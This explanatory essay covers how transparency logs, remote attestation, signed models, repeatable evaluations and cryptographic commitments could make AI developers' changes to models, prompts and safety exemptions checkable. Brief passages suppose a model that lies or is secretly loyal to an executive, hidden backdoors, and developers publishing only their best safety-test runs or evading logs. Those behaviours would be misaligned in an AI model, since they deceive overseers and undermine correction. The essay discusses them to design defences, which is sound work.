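Certificate authorities log their certificates because browsers reject unlogged ones. When an xAI employee changed Grok's prompt, no software outside the company could reject the altered chatbot.

An iPhone sends a request to Apple's AI servers only after confirming that they are running software whose hash is in a public log. Meta and Google have built related systems. All three companies built these systems to keep their own staff from reading users' data, but the same check could in principle expose changes to a model or its instructions.

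### How a distant computer proves what it is running

A server can't prove what it is running by sending a hash, because a dishonest server could send the hash of the approved software while running something else. Remote attestation addresses this by having the processor report the hash, signed with a private key that ordinary software can't read. The manufacturer vouches for the matching public key. The processor also provides a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected area that even the server's administrators can't access.

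Joined to a log, attestation works like this:

1. The company builds its server software and publishes the hash in a transparency log.
2. The server starts the software in the protected area. The hardware hashes each component before it runs and combines the hashes into one value, called a measurement.
3. The software generates a key pair. The hardware signs a statement containing the measurement and the new public key.
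4. The user's device checks that the signature leads back to the chip's manufacturer, then looks for the measurement in the log.
5. If both checks pass, the device encrypts the user's request with the public key. Only the measured software has the private key to decrypt it.

In simplified form, the hardware in step 2 computes:

```
m1 = SHA-256(0  || hash of the startup code)
m2 = SHA-256(m1 || hash of the operating system)
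m3 = SHA-256(m2 || hash of the model server)
```

Suppose an employee adds a line to the model server that copies every request to a file. The value of m3 changes, and the phone doesn't send the request because it can't find the new value in the log. The employee could replay a signed statement from an unaltered server, but would then receive requests that only the unaltered server can decrypt. To read any requests, the employee would have to put the altered software in the log, where outsiders could find it.

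A small service can do without a log. The journal app described in *confidential processing* (jer and extro, 2026) keeps the expected measurements in its own open-source code, so the company can't change what the app accepts without visibly releasing a new version to everyone. The app checks evidence from the AMD processor and the Nvidia graphics chip, and sends nothing if any check fails.

### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

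Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute (PCC) in 2024 for AI requests that are too demanding for a phone or laptop. The model has to read a request to answer it, so Apple couldn't protect it with the end-to-end encryption it uses for messages between users. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, a design description by its engineers, sets five requirements. The servers must use personal data only to answer the request and then delete it. Technology must enforce the guarantees. Administrators must be unable to bypass them, attackers must be unable to single out one user, and outside researchers must be able to verify all this.

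The original PCC servers use Apple's own chips and a cut-down operating system based on those of the iPhone and Mac. A separate security processor, the Secure Enclave, loads a list of permitted programs that Apple has signed, and nobody can add to it while the server is running. Apple left out remote login, debugging tools and general-purpose logging, so an engineer can't log in to a faulty server to diagnose it. Only performance measurements and other records that Apple has specified in advance can leave the server. The Secure Enclave also generates new random keys for the server's data storage at every restart, which makes any data left there unreadable.

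To use PCC, a phone prepares a request containing the prompt, the choice of model and some settings. A load balancer, which shares out work among the servers, returns a list of a few that are likely to be available. The phone checks their certificates and measurements, then encrypts the request so that only servers running a logged release can read it. A relay run by another company hides the phone's internet address, and a single-use credential shows that the request is valid without identifying the user. The load balancer therefore can't easily send a particular person's request to a server that an attacker controls.

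Apple promises to publish every production version of the software, including the operating system, for inspection. It also provides tools that simulate a PCC server on a Mac, releases some of the source code, and pays for reports of flaws. Outsiders have found some. *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026), from the security company Sentry, reports that one of the company's researchers received a $150,000 award for a flaw in PCC.

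However, researchers may have to wait for the software, because Apple has promised to publish it within 90 days of a release entering the log, or when relevant software updates become available if that is sooner. Until then, the log may show only that a new release exists. A harmful version could run unpublished for longer than the seven weeks that DigiNotar's false Google certificate was usable, although Apple would still have to publish it eventually or visibly break its promise.

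The log also can't show whether someone has tampered with a server's hardware. Apple photographs the components at high resolution before sealing each server, then checks it again at the data centre while an outside observer monitors the process. The accounting firm Ernst & Young examined Apple's claims about its controls over the system that prepares PCC servers for use. Its report, published by Apple (2026), covers May 2025 to April 2026.

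In June 2026, Apple extended PCC to servers in Google's data centres that use Nvidia graphics chips, Intel processors and Google's Titan security chip. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* says that Apple still controls the software and will publish all of it. An append-only ledger lists the Google hardware that belongs to the system. For any component that could leak user data if compromised, the attestation depends on at least two independent manufacturers. Apple planned to phase in the full protections during a summer preview and update its security guide later in the year.

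Apple's arrangement with Google divides power more than its original one did. For its own servers, Apple designs the chips, approves the software, publishes the log and writes the phone program that checks the log. If Apple wanted to cheat, it could change several of these together. On Google's servers, forging the attestation of a sensitive component should require help from a second manufacturer, though Apple still controls the phone.

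### Meta's and Google's versions

Meta announced Private Processing in April 2025 to let WhatsApp users summarise messages and use other AI tools without Meta reading their messages. It follows a similar sequence to PCC, but another company keeps the log. Meta's *Building Private Processing for AI tools on WhatsApp* (2025) says that the app compares the server's measurements with a third-party ledger before it sends a request. NCC Group's *Public Report* (2025), a security review, identifies Cloudflare as the ledger's operator. The ledger covers images (complete copies of the server software) and hashes of the language model's prompts.

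An outside log makes it harder for Meta to show one user a false history, but users must also trust Cloudflare. NCC Group did not review Cloudflare's services or how Cloudflare controls access to its keys, and the code NCC Group examined may differ from the version Meta launched.

Meta also promised to publish the images, according to The Hacker News' *WhatsApp Launches Private Processing* (2025). But an image is machine code, which is hard to read, so researchers want to know which source code produced it. With a reproducible build, anyone can compile the source and get an identical file with the same hash. Trail of Bits' *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing*, another audit, lists the lack of reproducible images as a high-severity problem because it hinders outside review. The auditors also found that log entries didn't expire, so an old version with known flaws could still match the log, though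 they rated this as informational only. Meta may have fixed these problems since the audit.

Google launched Private AI Compute in November 2025. Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) explains that the company publishes hashes of the server programs in a ledger before those programs handle users' requests. A Google service compares each server's measurements with internal reference values and gives the servers that pass a secret key. A user's device will communicate only with servers that can show they have this key.

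Google therefore decides which servers pass, and publishing the hashes doesn't let an outsider check that decision. At launch, Google had let outside auditors examine the system. It had not yet let independent experts inspect the attestation evidence, but planned to. NCC Group found that the timing of traffic through the relay could reveal users' identities in some conditions. Google judged the risk low because so many people use the system at once, according to The Hacker News' *Google Launches Private AI Compute* (2025).

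| | Apple | Meta | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs the log | Apple | Cloudflare | Google |
| What it covers | All code on the servers | Server images and prompt hashes | Server programs |
| Who decides whether a server passes | The user's device, using the log | The user's device, using the log | A Google service, using internal reference values |
| What outsiders can inspect | Published software, some source code and research tools | Promised images, which auditors could not reproduce from source | Ledger hashes. Attestation evidence was due later |

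All three systems were expanding in 2026. WhatsApp's Incognito Chat runs on Private Processing, according to PPC Land's *Meta's WhatsApp Incognito Chat puts AI conversations in a black box*. Pogorelec's *Meta locks itself out of user data on its AI glasses* (2026) reports that Meta is also bringing Private Processing to its glasses. Google DeepMind's *Advancing Private AI Compute with secure, server-side memory* (2026) announced a memory that persists across a user's devices. Private AI Compute originally discarded data at the end of each session, so a breach of the version with memory could expose much more.

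The leading chatbot developers are further behind. Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs published design principles in *Confidential Inference Systems* (June 2025). OpenAI began testing its Private Inference service with a small group of business customers in November 2026, according to *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (Faisal, 2026). At the end of 2026, most chatbot users could not make their devices refuse an unlogged version of the chatbot.

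### Are the weights and the prompt covered?

Attestation covers only what the hardware measures. If the measurement stops at the model server, someone can swap the weights or the system prompt and the device will notice nothing. A stricter system would add two steps to the calculation:

```
m4 = SHA-256(m3 || hash of the weights)
m5 = SHA-256(m4 || hash of the system prompt)
```

The server would sign m5, and a device would refuse any combination of software, weights and prompt that wasn't in the log. The company would need a new log entry for every prompt change. The server software would also have to prevent anyone from adding text later. Otherwise, someone could use a template gap like `extra_rules` to add instructions that aren't in the log.

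None of the three companies has clearly gone this far. Apple gives model files the same protection against tampering as its code, but its promise to log measurements mentions only code. The phone puts together the prompt, so any standing instructions Apple adds there would be part of the phone's software, not the server release. Meta comes closest on prompts because Cloudflare logs their hashes, but outsiders can't read a prompt unless Meta publishes the text. Google's description of its ledger mentions only programs.

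A check on people's phones would not have kept the altered Grok bot from reaching them, because its replies appeared as public posts on X. X could instead have refused to publish replies from a server without a logged prompt, but Musk controlled both X and xAI. By contrast, browsers can enforce CT partly because most CAs don't own a browser.

### When the hardware or the software fails

An attacker who extracts a chip's signing key can run any software and sign a statement that it is the approved version. The device's check passes because the approved version's hash is in the log. In one respect this is worse than a break-in at a CA, because a false certificate leaves a strange entry in a CT log, while a forged attestation can point to an old entry that looks normal.

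The risk is greatest when the log is supposed to restrain the company that owns the servers. Its staff can open the machines and connect equipment to them, and may have months to work undisturbed. Apple assumes that a skilled attacker may break into a few servers, so it designed its system to stop that attacker from choosing whose requests those servers receive. This protects a particular user's data but does less for someone who wants to know what instructions every user's model has received. Requiring two manufacturers helps more, as does the journal app's refusal to accept processors with outdated firmware.

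Some critics reject the approach for private messages because they doubt the hardware. *Secure Messaging and AI Remain In Conflict Despite the Promise of TEEs* (Portnoy and Klosowski, 2026) sets out the concerns of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. Methods that rely on mathematics alone are still too slow for large models. *OpenPcc* (2026), which presents an open version of Apple's design for widely available hardware, cites a system that computes on encrypted data at about 0.2 tokens (words or parts of words) per second. At that speed, a 300-token answer would take 25 minutes.

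More ordinary failures have already happened. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) describes two incidents at small providers in the autumn of 2026. At Phala, the breached server was running in a developer mode that bypassed the protection. At NEAR AI, the protected hardware worked, but an attacker exploited flaws in the software inside it. Attestation can show that a server is running a particular program even if that program has a serious flaw.

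The NEAR AI case also tested whether outsiders would find the flaws in published software. A company called teemoon had reviewed every NEAR AI release since July. In August it noted that some of the server's control functions required no password, but it missed two further weaknesses that made the attack possible. Miller knows of only one professional audit of the software that these small providers use, and volunteers do most of the other reviews. Four volunteer reviews, including Miller's own, had missed another flaw at a related service. Apple's and Meta's software gets more professional attention, but a log of software, like a log of certificates, needs competent readers.

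### Signing models that people download

People who run a model on their own computers can hash its files themselves, but they need to know the correct hash to compare the result with. *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem* (Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues, 2025) argues that the sites where people share models offer too little protection. Attackers have uploaded malware and models falsely presented as coming from well-known organisations. Researchers also found 1,681 leaked access tokens for Hugging Face, the largest such site, which could have let strangers replace models in other people's accounts.

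The paper proposes a system modelled on CT, using Sigstore, an existing project for signing open-source software:

1. The publisher's software creates a temporary key pair.
2. Sigstore's certificate authority, Fulcio, checks that the publisher controls an online identity, such as an email account, and issues a certificate that links it to the key.
3. The software signs a hash of the model and records the signature in Rekor, Sigstore's public log. The publisher can then discard the private key.
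4. A person who downloads the model checks the signature, the identity and the log entry.

Publishers don't have to keep a signing key safe for years, and can watch Rekor for signatures they didn't make. Users can tell whether they received the same version as everyone else. But a publisher can still sign a harmful model.

The scheme still needs someone to require it. Hugging Face already lets publishers sign their uploads in a different way, but Meiklejohn and colleagues cite research that found signatures on fewer than 2 per cent of its models. The main collection of Python software dropped its optional signatures after few publishers used them, and many of those signatures could not be verified. Maven Central, a collection of Java software, requires signatures. Meiklejohn and colleagues want model-sharing sites to take the lead. A site that rejected unsigned models would have much the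 same effect on publishers as Chrome's rule had on CAs.

The paper acknowledges the opposing view that other risks are more urgent and that the tools are changing too fast to settle on a solution now. This objection is weaker for model files, because signing them takes few resources. It is stronger for proofs about training, because no existing method can prove that a large model came from particular data without using extensive resources or disclosing the data.

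### Following a model from data to deployment

Users of a hosted model never receive its weights, so they can't check a signature on them. A provider could test a large model and then serve customers a smaller, cheaper one. *Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) describes a system from Intel that would create a chain of records to rule this out.

At each stage of a model's development, a program inside the provider's system records hashes of the inputs and outputs, and protected hardware attests to which software ran. Suppose training data with hash A goes into training program B and produces weights with hash C. The test results must refer to C, and the server must load C. If the provider substitutes weights with hash D after the tests, the hash of the loaded weights no longer matches the one in the test results. A separate transparency service stores the records, and a customer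 or regulator compares them with what they expected.

The prototype handled additional training of two fairly small language models, BERT and a model that ranks search results, which is a much smaller task than tracking a frontier model across several data centres. Spoczynski and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which protected processors slowed models such as Llama 2 by less than 10 per cent. Atlas assumes that the transparency service is honest and that the hardware has no known flaws, and it excludes physical attacks. CT makes weaker assumptions because its readers can expose a dishonest log.

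### Can anyone repeat the tests?

A hash identifies a model but does not show how it behaves. A developer can log the exact weights of a model that lies or is secretly loyal to the chief executive. The hash is informative about behaviour only if it is tied to evidence such as test results.

A 2026 proposal would do this in three steps. The developer would put a hash of each deployed version in the model's public name, so that two versions could not both be called "Model 4.5". It would run the safety tests behind its published claims inside protected hardware, which would record the complete transcripts, hashes of the inputs and an attestation. Finally, it would place a copy of the exact model in escrow, to be released on a schedule fixed in advance, for example once public models were at least as capable in every area of risk the developer tracked. Anyone could then hash the released model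 and rerun the tests.

Google DeepMind has tried something related to the second step. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced a pilot of model tests inside cryptographically secure environments.

The reruns are useful only if the model gives the same answers again, which language models often don't. Many services choose each token partly at random. A tester can deal with this by recording the starting number for the random generator, or by always choosing the token with the highest score. Even then, small rounding differences can change the answer. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order of an addition can affect the result. With three digits:

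```
(100 + 0.4) + 0.4  =  100 + 0.4  =  100
100 + (0.4 + 0.4)  =  100 + 0.8  =  101
```

Real chips keep more digits, but they perform billions of additions, and the order of those additions may depend on how many requests the chip is handling at once. If two tokens have almost equal scores, a tiny difference can change which one scores higher, and everything the model writes afterwards may differ. If this happens to one token in 10,000, a transcript of 5,000 tokens has a chance of 1 − 0.9999^5000, or about 39 per cent, of diverging from the original even though nobody cheated.

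A mismatch would therefore prove little, and a developer that had invented a transcript could blame rounding. Repeatable inference fixes the order of every calculation, so one different token would be evidence that the weights, software, settings or transcript had changed. The developer would have to preserve the serving software and settings along with the weights, and answers might be slower.

A perfect match still wouldn't show that the transcripts were complete. A developer could run a safety test ten times and publish only the best result, and every token in it would be genuine. To prevent this, the developer could log the test plan beforehand, and the protected hardware could number every run, so that a missing run would leave a gap in the numbering.

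Developers may also be reluctant to put valuable weights in escrow, or may have good reason to keep a dangerous model private. Until the release, outsiders would depend on the hardware's attestation. A zero-knowledge proof could show, without revealing the weights, that the committed model had produced a given answer, but MIRI's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* estimates that this slows a model down by several orders of magnitude.

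## How much can be logged without exposing users and secrets?

A website shows its certificate to every visitor, so a public log of certificates usually reveals little. A log of decisions about AI systems could expose the names of security customers, text that helps people get around a filter, and orders from governments. Even CT, which puts much less confidential information at risk, led to a privacy dispute that lasted years.

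### Why CT publishes every name

Many organisations use publicly trusted certificates on servers that only their own staff can reach. Anyone who reads the logs, including attackers looking for targets, can see from an entry for payroll.example.com that the server exists. From April 2014, engineers worked on ways to redact such names, according to the IETF's *State of Redaction*. The log would show only ?.example.com, and the owner would still learn that a CA had issued a certificate for some address under its domain.

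One version, by Stradling and Messeri (2017), in *Certificate Transparency: Domain Label Redaction*, replaced the hidden word with a hash. In simplified form:

```
logged name = "?" || SHA-256(key identifier || "payroll") || ".example.com"
```

The key identifier appears in the public entry, so the domain's owner can hash the names it uses and look for a match. A stranger can do the same with a list of common names, and would quickly guess a name like "payroll". Stradling and Messeri also considered mixing in a random value that only the final certificate would contain. This would stop strangers from guessing, but it would also stop the owner from deciphering the entry for a false certificate, because the attacker would have the certificate containing the random value.

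CAs with large business customers argued hardest for redaction. Kirk Hall of Entrust wrote in *New RFC on CT Domain Label Redaction* (2017) that many firms couldn't install a private root on every contractor's devices. Wildcard certificates would also hide the names of internal sites, but firms using them are tempted to use one key on hundreds of servers. Others feared that some owners would leave internal sites unencrypted rather than publish the sites' names.

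Google's Chrome team was not persuaded. Sleevi (2016), in *Policy Discussion*, describes someone who buys example.com and finds old log entries for ?.example.com. The buyer can't tell whether the previous owner still has a working certificate for www.example.com or only for a forgotten test server. Hall proposed that CAs reveal the full name to anyone who proved they owned the domain, but the original applicant might object. Mozilla's *CA/CT Redaction* points out that if the applicant can veto the request, an attacker can use the veto against the real owner.

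Symantec tried redaction in 2016 without waiting for agreement. Ayer's *Why Chrome 53 is Rejecting Chase Bank's Symantec Certificate* found that Chase and United Airlines had pointlessly redacted the names of public websites. Chrome rejected the certificates. Symantec sent its redacted entries to a separate log, but anyone could copy them to other logs, and one turned up in two logs that Chrome trusted. Anyone who finds an unredacted certificate can log that too, and nobody can remove it afterward.

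In May 2016 Sleevi announced in *Name Redaction* that Chrome would not accept redacted entries unless someone resolved these problems. Stradling and Messeri's draft expired in July 2017, and Stradling was willing to resume work only if there was progress on Google's concerns. That November, Eric Mill of the US General Services Administration wrote that neither his agency nor the Defense Department was asking for redaction for the public root they planned (quoted in Sleevi, 2017). Chromium still has no plans to support redaction.

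Organisations that want secrecy can use a wildcard certificate, or a private CA that is outside CT. An AI log couldn't safely let developers leave decisions out, because the ones they would most want to omit, such as internal use of an unrestricted model, are among the easiest to abuse. It would have to record those decisions and hide parts of the entries. The CT dispute suggests that the visible part must include what readers need to recognise abuse, and that the organisation under scrutiny should not be free to choose what to hide.

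### Ways to publish part of an entry

| Method | What it proves | What it leaves to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Commitment | The developer had fixed this exact value when it made the entry | The value is true, and the developer will reveal it |
| Delayed release | The text published later is the text logged earlier | The developer will publish on time, and the delay does no harm |
| Named inspectors | The inspectors have the record that the public entry refers to | They understand it, keep it safe and speak up |
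| Published totals | The total matches the numbers that went into it | Those numbers are right |
| Zero-knowledge proof | One precise statement about hidden values is true | The hidden values describe real events |

**Commitments.** Suppose a developer lifts a model's cybersecurity restrictions for a customer it doesn't want to name. A plain hash of the name would not hide it, because anyone could hash a list of security companies and look for a match. The developer therefore adds a salt, a long random number that it keeps secret:

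```
commitment = SHA-256("customer" || salt || "Northbridge Security")
```

A 128-bit salt has 2^128 possible values, about 3.4 × 10^38, which is too many to guess. To open the commitment, the developer reveals the name and the salt, and anyone can repeat the calculation. The developer can't find a different name and salt that produce the same commitment.

In *Verifiable AI Governance and Data Privacy Records*, Reilly (2026) proposes a register of AI systems with a separate commitment for each confidential field. The proposal is one person's draft and has no formal standing. In its example, the public can see that a customer-support assistant is in use, handles personal data and has a human in the loop. The company can tell one customer where the system processes data without revealing anything else.

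Reilly would keep users' prompts and the model's answers out of the register, even as commitments. Someone who obtained the salt could use a commitment to confirm a guess about what a user wrote.

A company that must delete a committed value under a privacy law can destroy the value and the salt. The commitment stays in the log, but nobody can open it. Reilly acknowledges that courts may not accept this as deletion. A developer could also destroy the salt to hide an embarrassing decision, so a second organisation should hold a copy of the value and salt for acts of authority.

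A developer could log sensitive text now and publish it later. For example, a system prompt might list the phrases the developer uses to detect people seeking help with a weapon. The developer could log a commitment to the prompt, with a date six months away for publishing the text, and any reader could then see which entries were overdue. But readers can't object to an instruction they haven't seen. Even a two-day delay would have kept the Grok instruction about South Africa hidden until after xAI had explained itself.

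**Named inspectors.** A developer could give the customer's name and the salt to a few auditors, who would check them against the public commitment, so the developer couldn't name a different customer to each auditor. But anyone who receives information can pass it on, which Bluemke, Collins and colleagues call the copy problem in *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases*. Reilly tries to discourage leaks by putting the recipient's name in a signed statement that comes with the disclosure. However, a leaker could pass on the customer's name and the salt without the statement, and anyone could verify them against the log.

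Inspectors can sometimes check private data without getting a copy of it. Bluemke and colleagues describe software that runs an outsider's test on the data and returns only the result. A project involving Twitter, Microsoft and three governments planned to use it to let researchers examine the companies' recommendation systems. An auditor of an AI developer could learn how many exemptions had passed their end date, for example, without seeing the customers' names.

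**Published totals.** Suppose three developers want to publish the total number of customers for whom they have lifted restrictions, but not their individual numbers, which are 4, 7 and 2. Each splits its number into three random-looking shares that add up to it and sends one share to each of three trustees. Only the last two digits of any sum are kept, so 104 counts as 4.

```
                 trustee 1   trustee 2   trustee 3
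developer A (4)      61          38           5
developer B (7)      20          90          97
developer C (2)      45          12          45
sum                  26          40          47

26 + 40 + 47 = 113, which counts as 13
```

The trustees publish their sums, which give the correct total of 13. They could work out one developer's number only if all three pooled their shares. This is a simple form of secure multiparty computation, in which several parties calculate a result without showing one another their data. The method can't detect a developer that enters 2 when the real number is 20. It also offers little privacy in small groups. If there are only two developers, each can subtract its own number from the total to get the other's.

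**Zero-knowledge proofs.** A developer can log one cryptographic commitment to the name of the customer its safety committee approved and another to the name of the customer that received access. A zero-knowledge proof can then show that the two hidden names are the same without revealing the name. Producing a valid proof of a false statement is infeasible.

These proofs can also cover decisions under secret rules. *Automated Verification of Accountability in Security Protocols* (2018) models a system in which a public log holds commitments to a rule, an input and a result, along with a proof that applying the rule to the input gives that result. An AI developer that keeps its exemption criteria secret to stop applicants from gaming them could commit to the criteria once and then prove that each decision followed them.

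The statement being proved has to be precise. A developer could prove that a prompt doesn't contain the name of any election candidate, but not that the prompt is politically neutral. A prompt that names no candidate can still favour one. *ServeGuard* (2026) proves a similarly narrow statement about a model, namely that a secret component has a particular mathematical form. Proofs about short records take much less computation than proofs that a large model gave a particular answer.

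### A public ledger for secret surveillance orders

*Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* (Frankle, Park and colleagues, 2018) combines most of these methods to make secret US surveillance orders accountable to the public. *Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws*, an earlier paper by two of the same team, Goldwasser and Park, proposes a related use of cryptography for secret laws.

US investigators often need a judge's order to get someone's data from a technology company. The judge may seal the order, which hides it from the public, and forbid the company to tell the user. In 2016 Google received 27,850 requests from US law enforcement, covering 57,392 accounts. The public knows this only because Google chose to publish the figures. Seals are supposed to be temporary, but Stephen Smith, a federal magistrate judge, found that courts often forgot to lift them.

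Secrecy also makes abuse easier. In 2016 police arrested a Brooklyn prosecutor accused of forging judges' signatures for about a year to eavesdrop on a love interest.

Frankle and colleagues make different assumptions about each party. They trust courts to follow the rules, but want to stop court staff from learning about other courts' cases. They assume that law enforcement agencies and companies may cheat. The public, which includes suspects, can only read the ledger. An order passes through the system like this:

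1. The judge approves the order and posts a commitment to it, along with the date on which the seal expires.
2. The agency sends its request to the company. It also posts a commitment to the request and a zero-knowledge proof that the request matches the order, for example that both name the same email account.
3. The company checks the judge's signature and the agency's commitment, then hands over the data. It posts a commitment to the data and a proof that it supplied only what the order allowed.
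4. Anyone can check the proofs immediately. When the seal expires, anyone can ask the court to open its commitment.

An agency with a forged order couldn't produce a valid proof, because no judge's commitment would match the order. A proof that identifies a particular order may reveal too much, because it shows when the agency acted on that order. The agency can instead prove that its request matches one of many recent orders without saying which.

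The courts also publish totals. Each judge splits a number, such as how many orders the judge issued to Google in six months, into 12 shares and sends one to each of the 12 federal circuit courts, which calculate the total together. The individual numbers stay secret as long as at least one circuit court's server is secure. Judges don't all have to be online at once, as they would if they did the calculation themselves.

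| Task | Measured result |
|---|---|
| Add numbers from 300 judges who all take part directly | Nearly 8 minutes |
| Add numbers from 1,000 judges through 12 circuit courts | Less than 20 seconds |
| Create a proof | A few seconds to a couple of minutes |
| Size of a proof | 287 bytes |
| Check that two hidden values match | A few milliseconds |
| Check that a hidden value matches one of 1,000 others | About a third of a second |

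Frankle and colleagues ran these tests with random data on a single 16-core computer, so the times leave out communication delays between courthouses. The 20 seconds also excludes the time judges would take to send their shares. Harder questions, such as how many courts had issued more than ten orders to Google, took tens of minutes with about 250 judges. That would still be fast enough for a report published once or twice a year, and an AI developer could accept similar computing times for reports on its exemptions.

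The proofs depend on a one-time setup that uses secret random numbers. Anyone who kept all of those numbers could forge proofs, so several institutions would have to generate them together. The setup is safe if at least one institution destroys its part. The team's software also proves only that hidden values match, not whether a judge was right to approve the surveillance.

The greatest weakness is that cryptography can't force people to record what they really did. If an agency logs one request and sends another, the company can notice and tell the judge. But if the two collude, they can post nothing or post matching false records. Frankle and colleagues rely on judges to ask for the proper records when the data appears as evidence in court, which wouldn't help if the agency never intended to prosecute anyone.

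The project page *AUDIT* (Frankle and colleagues, 2018) mentions no court that has adopted the system. Judge Smith supported the idea, but he spoke of what courts might do "once this proof of concept becomes reality" (*MIT CSAIL's cryptographic system encourages transparency w/public log of data requests*, 2018).

An AI developer could use the same steps for exemptions, with the safety committee acting as the judge, the sales team as the agency, and whoever runs the servers as the company. But the courts, agencies and companies in the original design are separate institutions that can report one another. In an AI company, all three groups may answer to the same chief executive, which makes collusion much easier. It would help if an outsider involved in the transaction, such as the customer or the cloud company hosting the model, also had to post a record.

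### Public entries or trusted readers?

The alternative to a public log is giving the complete records to a limited group, as Forethought suggests for sensitive uses of AI. The size of the group matters. Suppose, for illustration, that each inspector has a 2 per cent chance of leaking secrets in a given year and a 50 per cent chance of staying silent about an abuse.

| Inspectors | Chance of at least one leak | Chance that all stay silent |
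|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 per cent | 3 per cent |
| 20 | 33 per cent | About one in a million |

A larger group leaks more but is harder to silence. But the second column of results is too optimistic because it assumes that inspectors decide independently. If the developer appoints or pays them all, they may share a reason to keep quiet. A government could also forbid them all to speak, as judges do with companies in surveillance cases. Bluemke and colleagues call the general difficulty the recursive oversight problem. Someone has to oversee the inspectors, who now know even more than the people they inspect.

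Anyone can raise an alarm about a public entry. The people who noticed Fina's certificates for 1.1.1.1 had no official role, and a list of inspectors drawn up in advance would probably have left them out. Once others have copied an entry, nobody can withdraw it, so pressuring the developer to remove it no longer works. This also makes the damage permanent if the entry reveals a security weakness.

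Even an entry with all its details hidden reveals some information. Reilly points out that a burst of suspensions would suggest a problem before the developer announced one. He suggests publishing entries on a fixed schedule and giving them all the same fields. The schedule would delay any alarm, so daily publication would be much safer than monthly.

The strongest arrangement would combine the two approaches. Every act of authority would get a public entry with at least its type, date and a commitment to the details. System prompts for widely used chatbots would normally appear in full, since many are already public. For exemptions and security filters, the developer would publish totals and open the commitments to inspectors chosen by several independent bodies.

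An AI developer could let customers check the log entries about themselves without exposing everyone else's. When a CA representative wanted to log certificates that contained email addresses, Sleevi recommended the approach of CONIKS, a directory system from Princeton that works this way.

The public part would be useful even to readers who couldn't open any of the commitments. Journalists, for example, could count how often a developer withheld the text of a prompt change. They could see from the count if developers began to hide routine changes, as Chase and United hid the names of public websites.

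## Would a public log restrain insiders who control an AI system?

The intruder at DigiNotar had to break in before changing the company's records, but a chief executive or senior administrator at an AI company may already be able to change the model, lift its restrictions and decide what staff write down.

### One login for everything

Large companies usually manage access through one identity system, which gives every other program an employee's identity and group memberships. Suppose an AI company has separate groups for people who can load a system prompt, people who can switch off a safety filter, and reviewers who sign log entries. Even if nobody belongs to more than one group, whoever runs the identity system can add a name to any of them or take over a colleague's account. They could make a change, approve it twice and write the log entry, and every signature would be valid. DigiNotar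 had a similar weakness, since one administrator's account gave access to all its CA servers.

Some designers of logs for AI systems state that their designs do not protect against insiders with full control. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (Beshane, 2026) presents RuntimeGuard-AI, a prototype that records the decisions of a program that checks requests to a model. The prototype has no defence against an administrator who replaces the code, keys, logs and verification settings together. *Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) describes PunkGo, which records what AI agents do on a person's own computer. Anyone with full control of that computer could stop PunkGo, alter the stored entries and rebuild the Merkle tree.

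Dividing control helps, though each division leaves something open.

| Safeguard | What the administrator can no longer do alone | What the administrator can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Another organisation runs the log | Delete or rewrite old entries | Submit false entries, or none |
| Reviewers' signing keys are outside the identity system | Sign as a reviewer | Persuade or order reviewers to sign |
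| Witnesses sign the log's state | Show people different histories, even with the log operator's help | Submit false entries, or none |
| Servers refuse changes that have no entry | Make the change by the normal route without logging it | Describe the change falsely, or use a route the servers don't check |

Separate keys help only if separate people hold them, and Abak (2026) warns that one person can control several. *AIREP*, a proposed format for records of AI decisions, therefore treats a witness as independent only if it has its own identity and key and the person checking the record has accepted it as independent.

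Someone also has to maintain the list of keys that belong to reviewers. If the company's identity system produces that list, its administrator can add a reviewer who doesn't exist. In AIREP, the person checking a record keeps the list of accepted keys, and a key that appears only in the record doesn't count. An AI company could have an outside body keep its list and confirm each new reviewer in person, though the chief executive could still appoint loyal reviewers.

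### A sound log can hold false entries

A log can be sound, meaning that nobody can alter or remove an entry without detection, and still contain false entries. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how cryptography and AI can support each other, gives an example involving blockchains, which are append-only records kept jointly by many computers. If a program wrongly labels an AI-generated picture as human-made and someone records the label, the blockchain "preserves that error permanently".

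Better equipment doesn't entirely solve this. Some cameras sign each photograph to show where it came from, but Allen and colleagues point out that a person can use such a camera to photograph an AI-generated picture on a good screen. The signature then correctly shows that the camera took the photograph, even though the scene is fake.

The survey applies the same reasoning to AI models. A record of a model's answer does not prove that the model produced it, and a list of training data does not prove what the developer trained on. Even people who have the weights have no generally effective way to find a hidden backdoor. Allen and colleagues see a use for published hashes of downloadable models, but outsiders have no file to hash for an exemption or a reason for a change.

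Missing entries are harder to detect than false ones. An investigator can try to disprove a false entry, but has to learn about an unlogged act in some other way. Numbering the entries exposes later deletions but not acts that were never entered. Certificate Transparency has an advantage here because an attacker must show the false certificate to a browser, which can check for evidence that it was logged. An executive who uses an unrestricted model inside the company doesn't have to show anything to anyone outside.

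### Records of what agents do

AI agents can send emails, change files and run code with little supervision. Companies can also use them to change permissions and deploy models, so a record of an agent's actions may include uses of authority.

AIREP divides each event into four kinds of record. Suppose a safety committee ends a customer's exemption from some restrictions:

1. A decision record contains the committee's order.
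2. A control record reports that someone sent the order, or that the server received it.
3. An execution record contains the server's report that it removed the exemption.
4. An effect record reports what an observer found afterwards, for example that the model now refuses the customer's restricted requests.

A company could announce the decision and never carry it out, and a single log entry reading "exemption ended" would not show whether it had done so. AIREP also compares a hash of the authorised action with a hash of the action the server reports. The checking software marks absent records as missing instead of assuming success. But Abak acknowledges that someone with a valid key can sign a false report at any stage or leave events out.

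Abak's tests checked correctness but did not measure speed. All 54 commands in the release test succeeded. An outside programmer's verification software agreed with the expected results in 17 of 18 cases, and the project attributes the one disagreement to a mistake in the expected results. By mid-September 2026, nobody outside the project had provided qualifying evidence of software that creates records in the current format.

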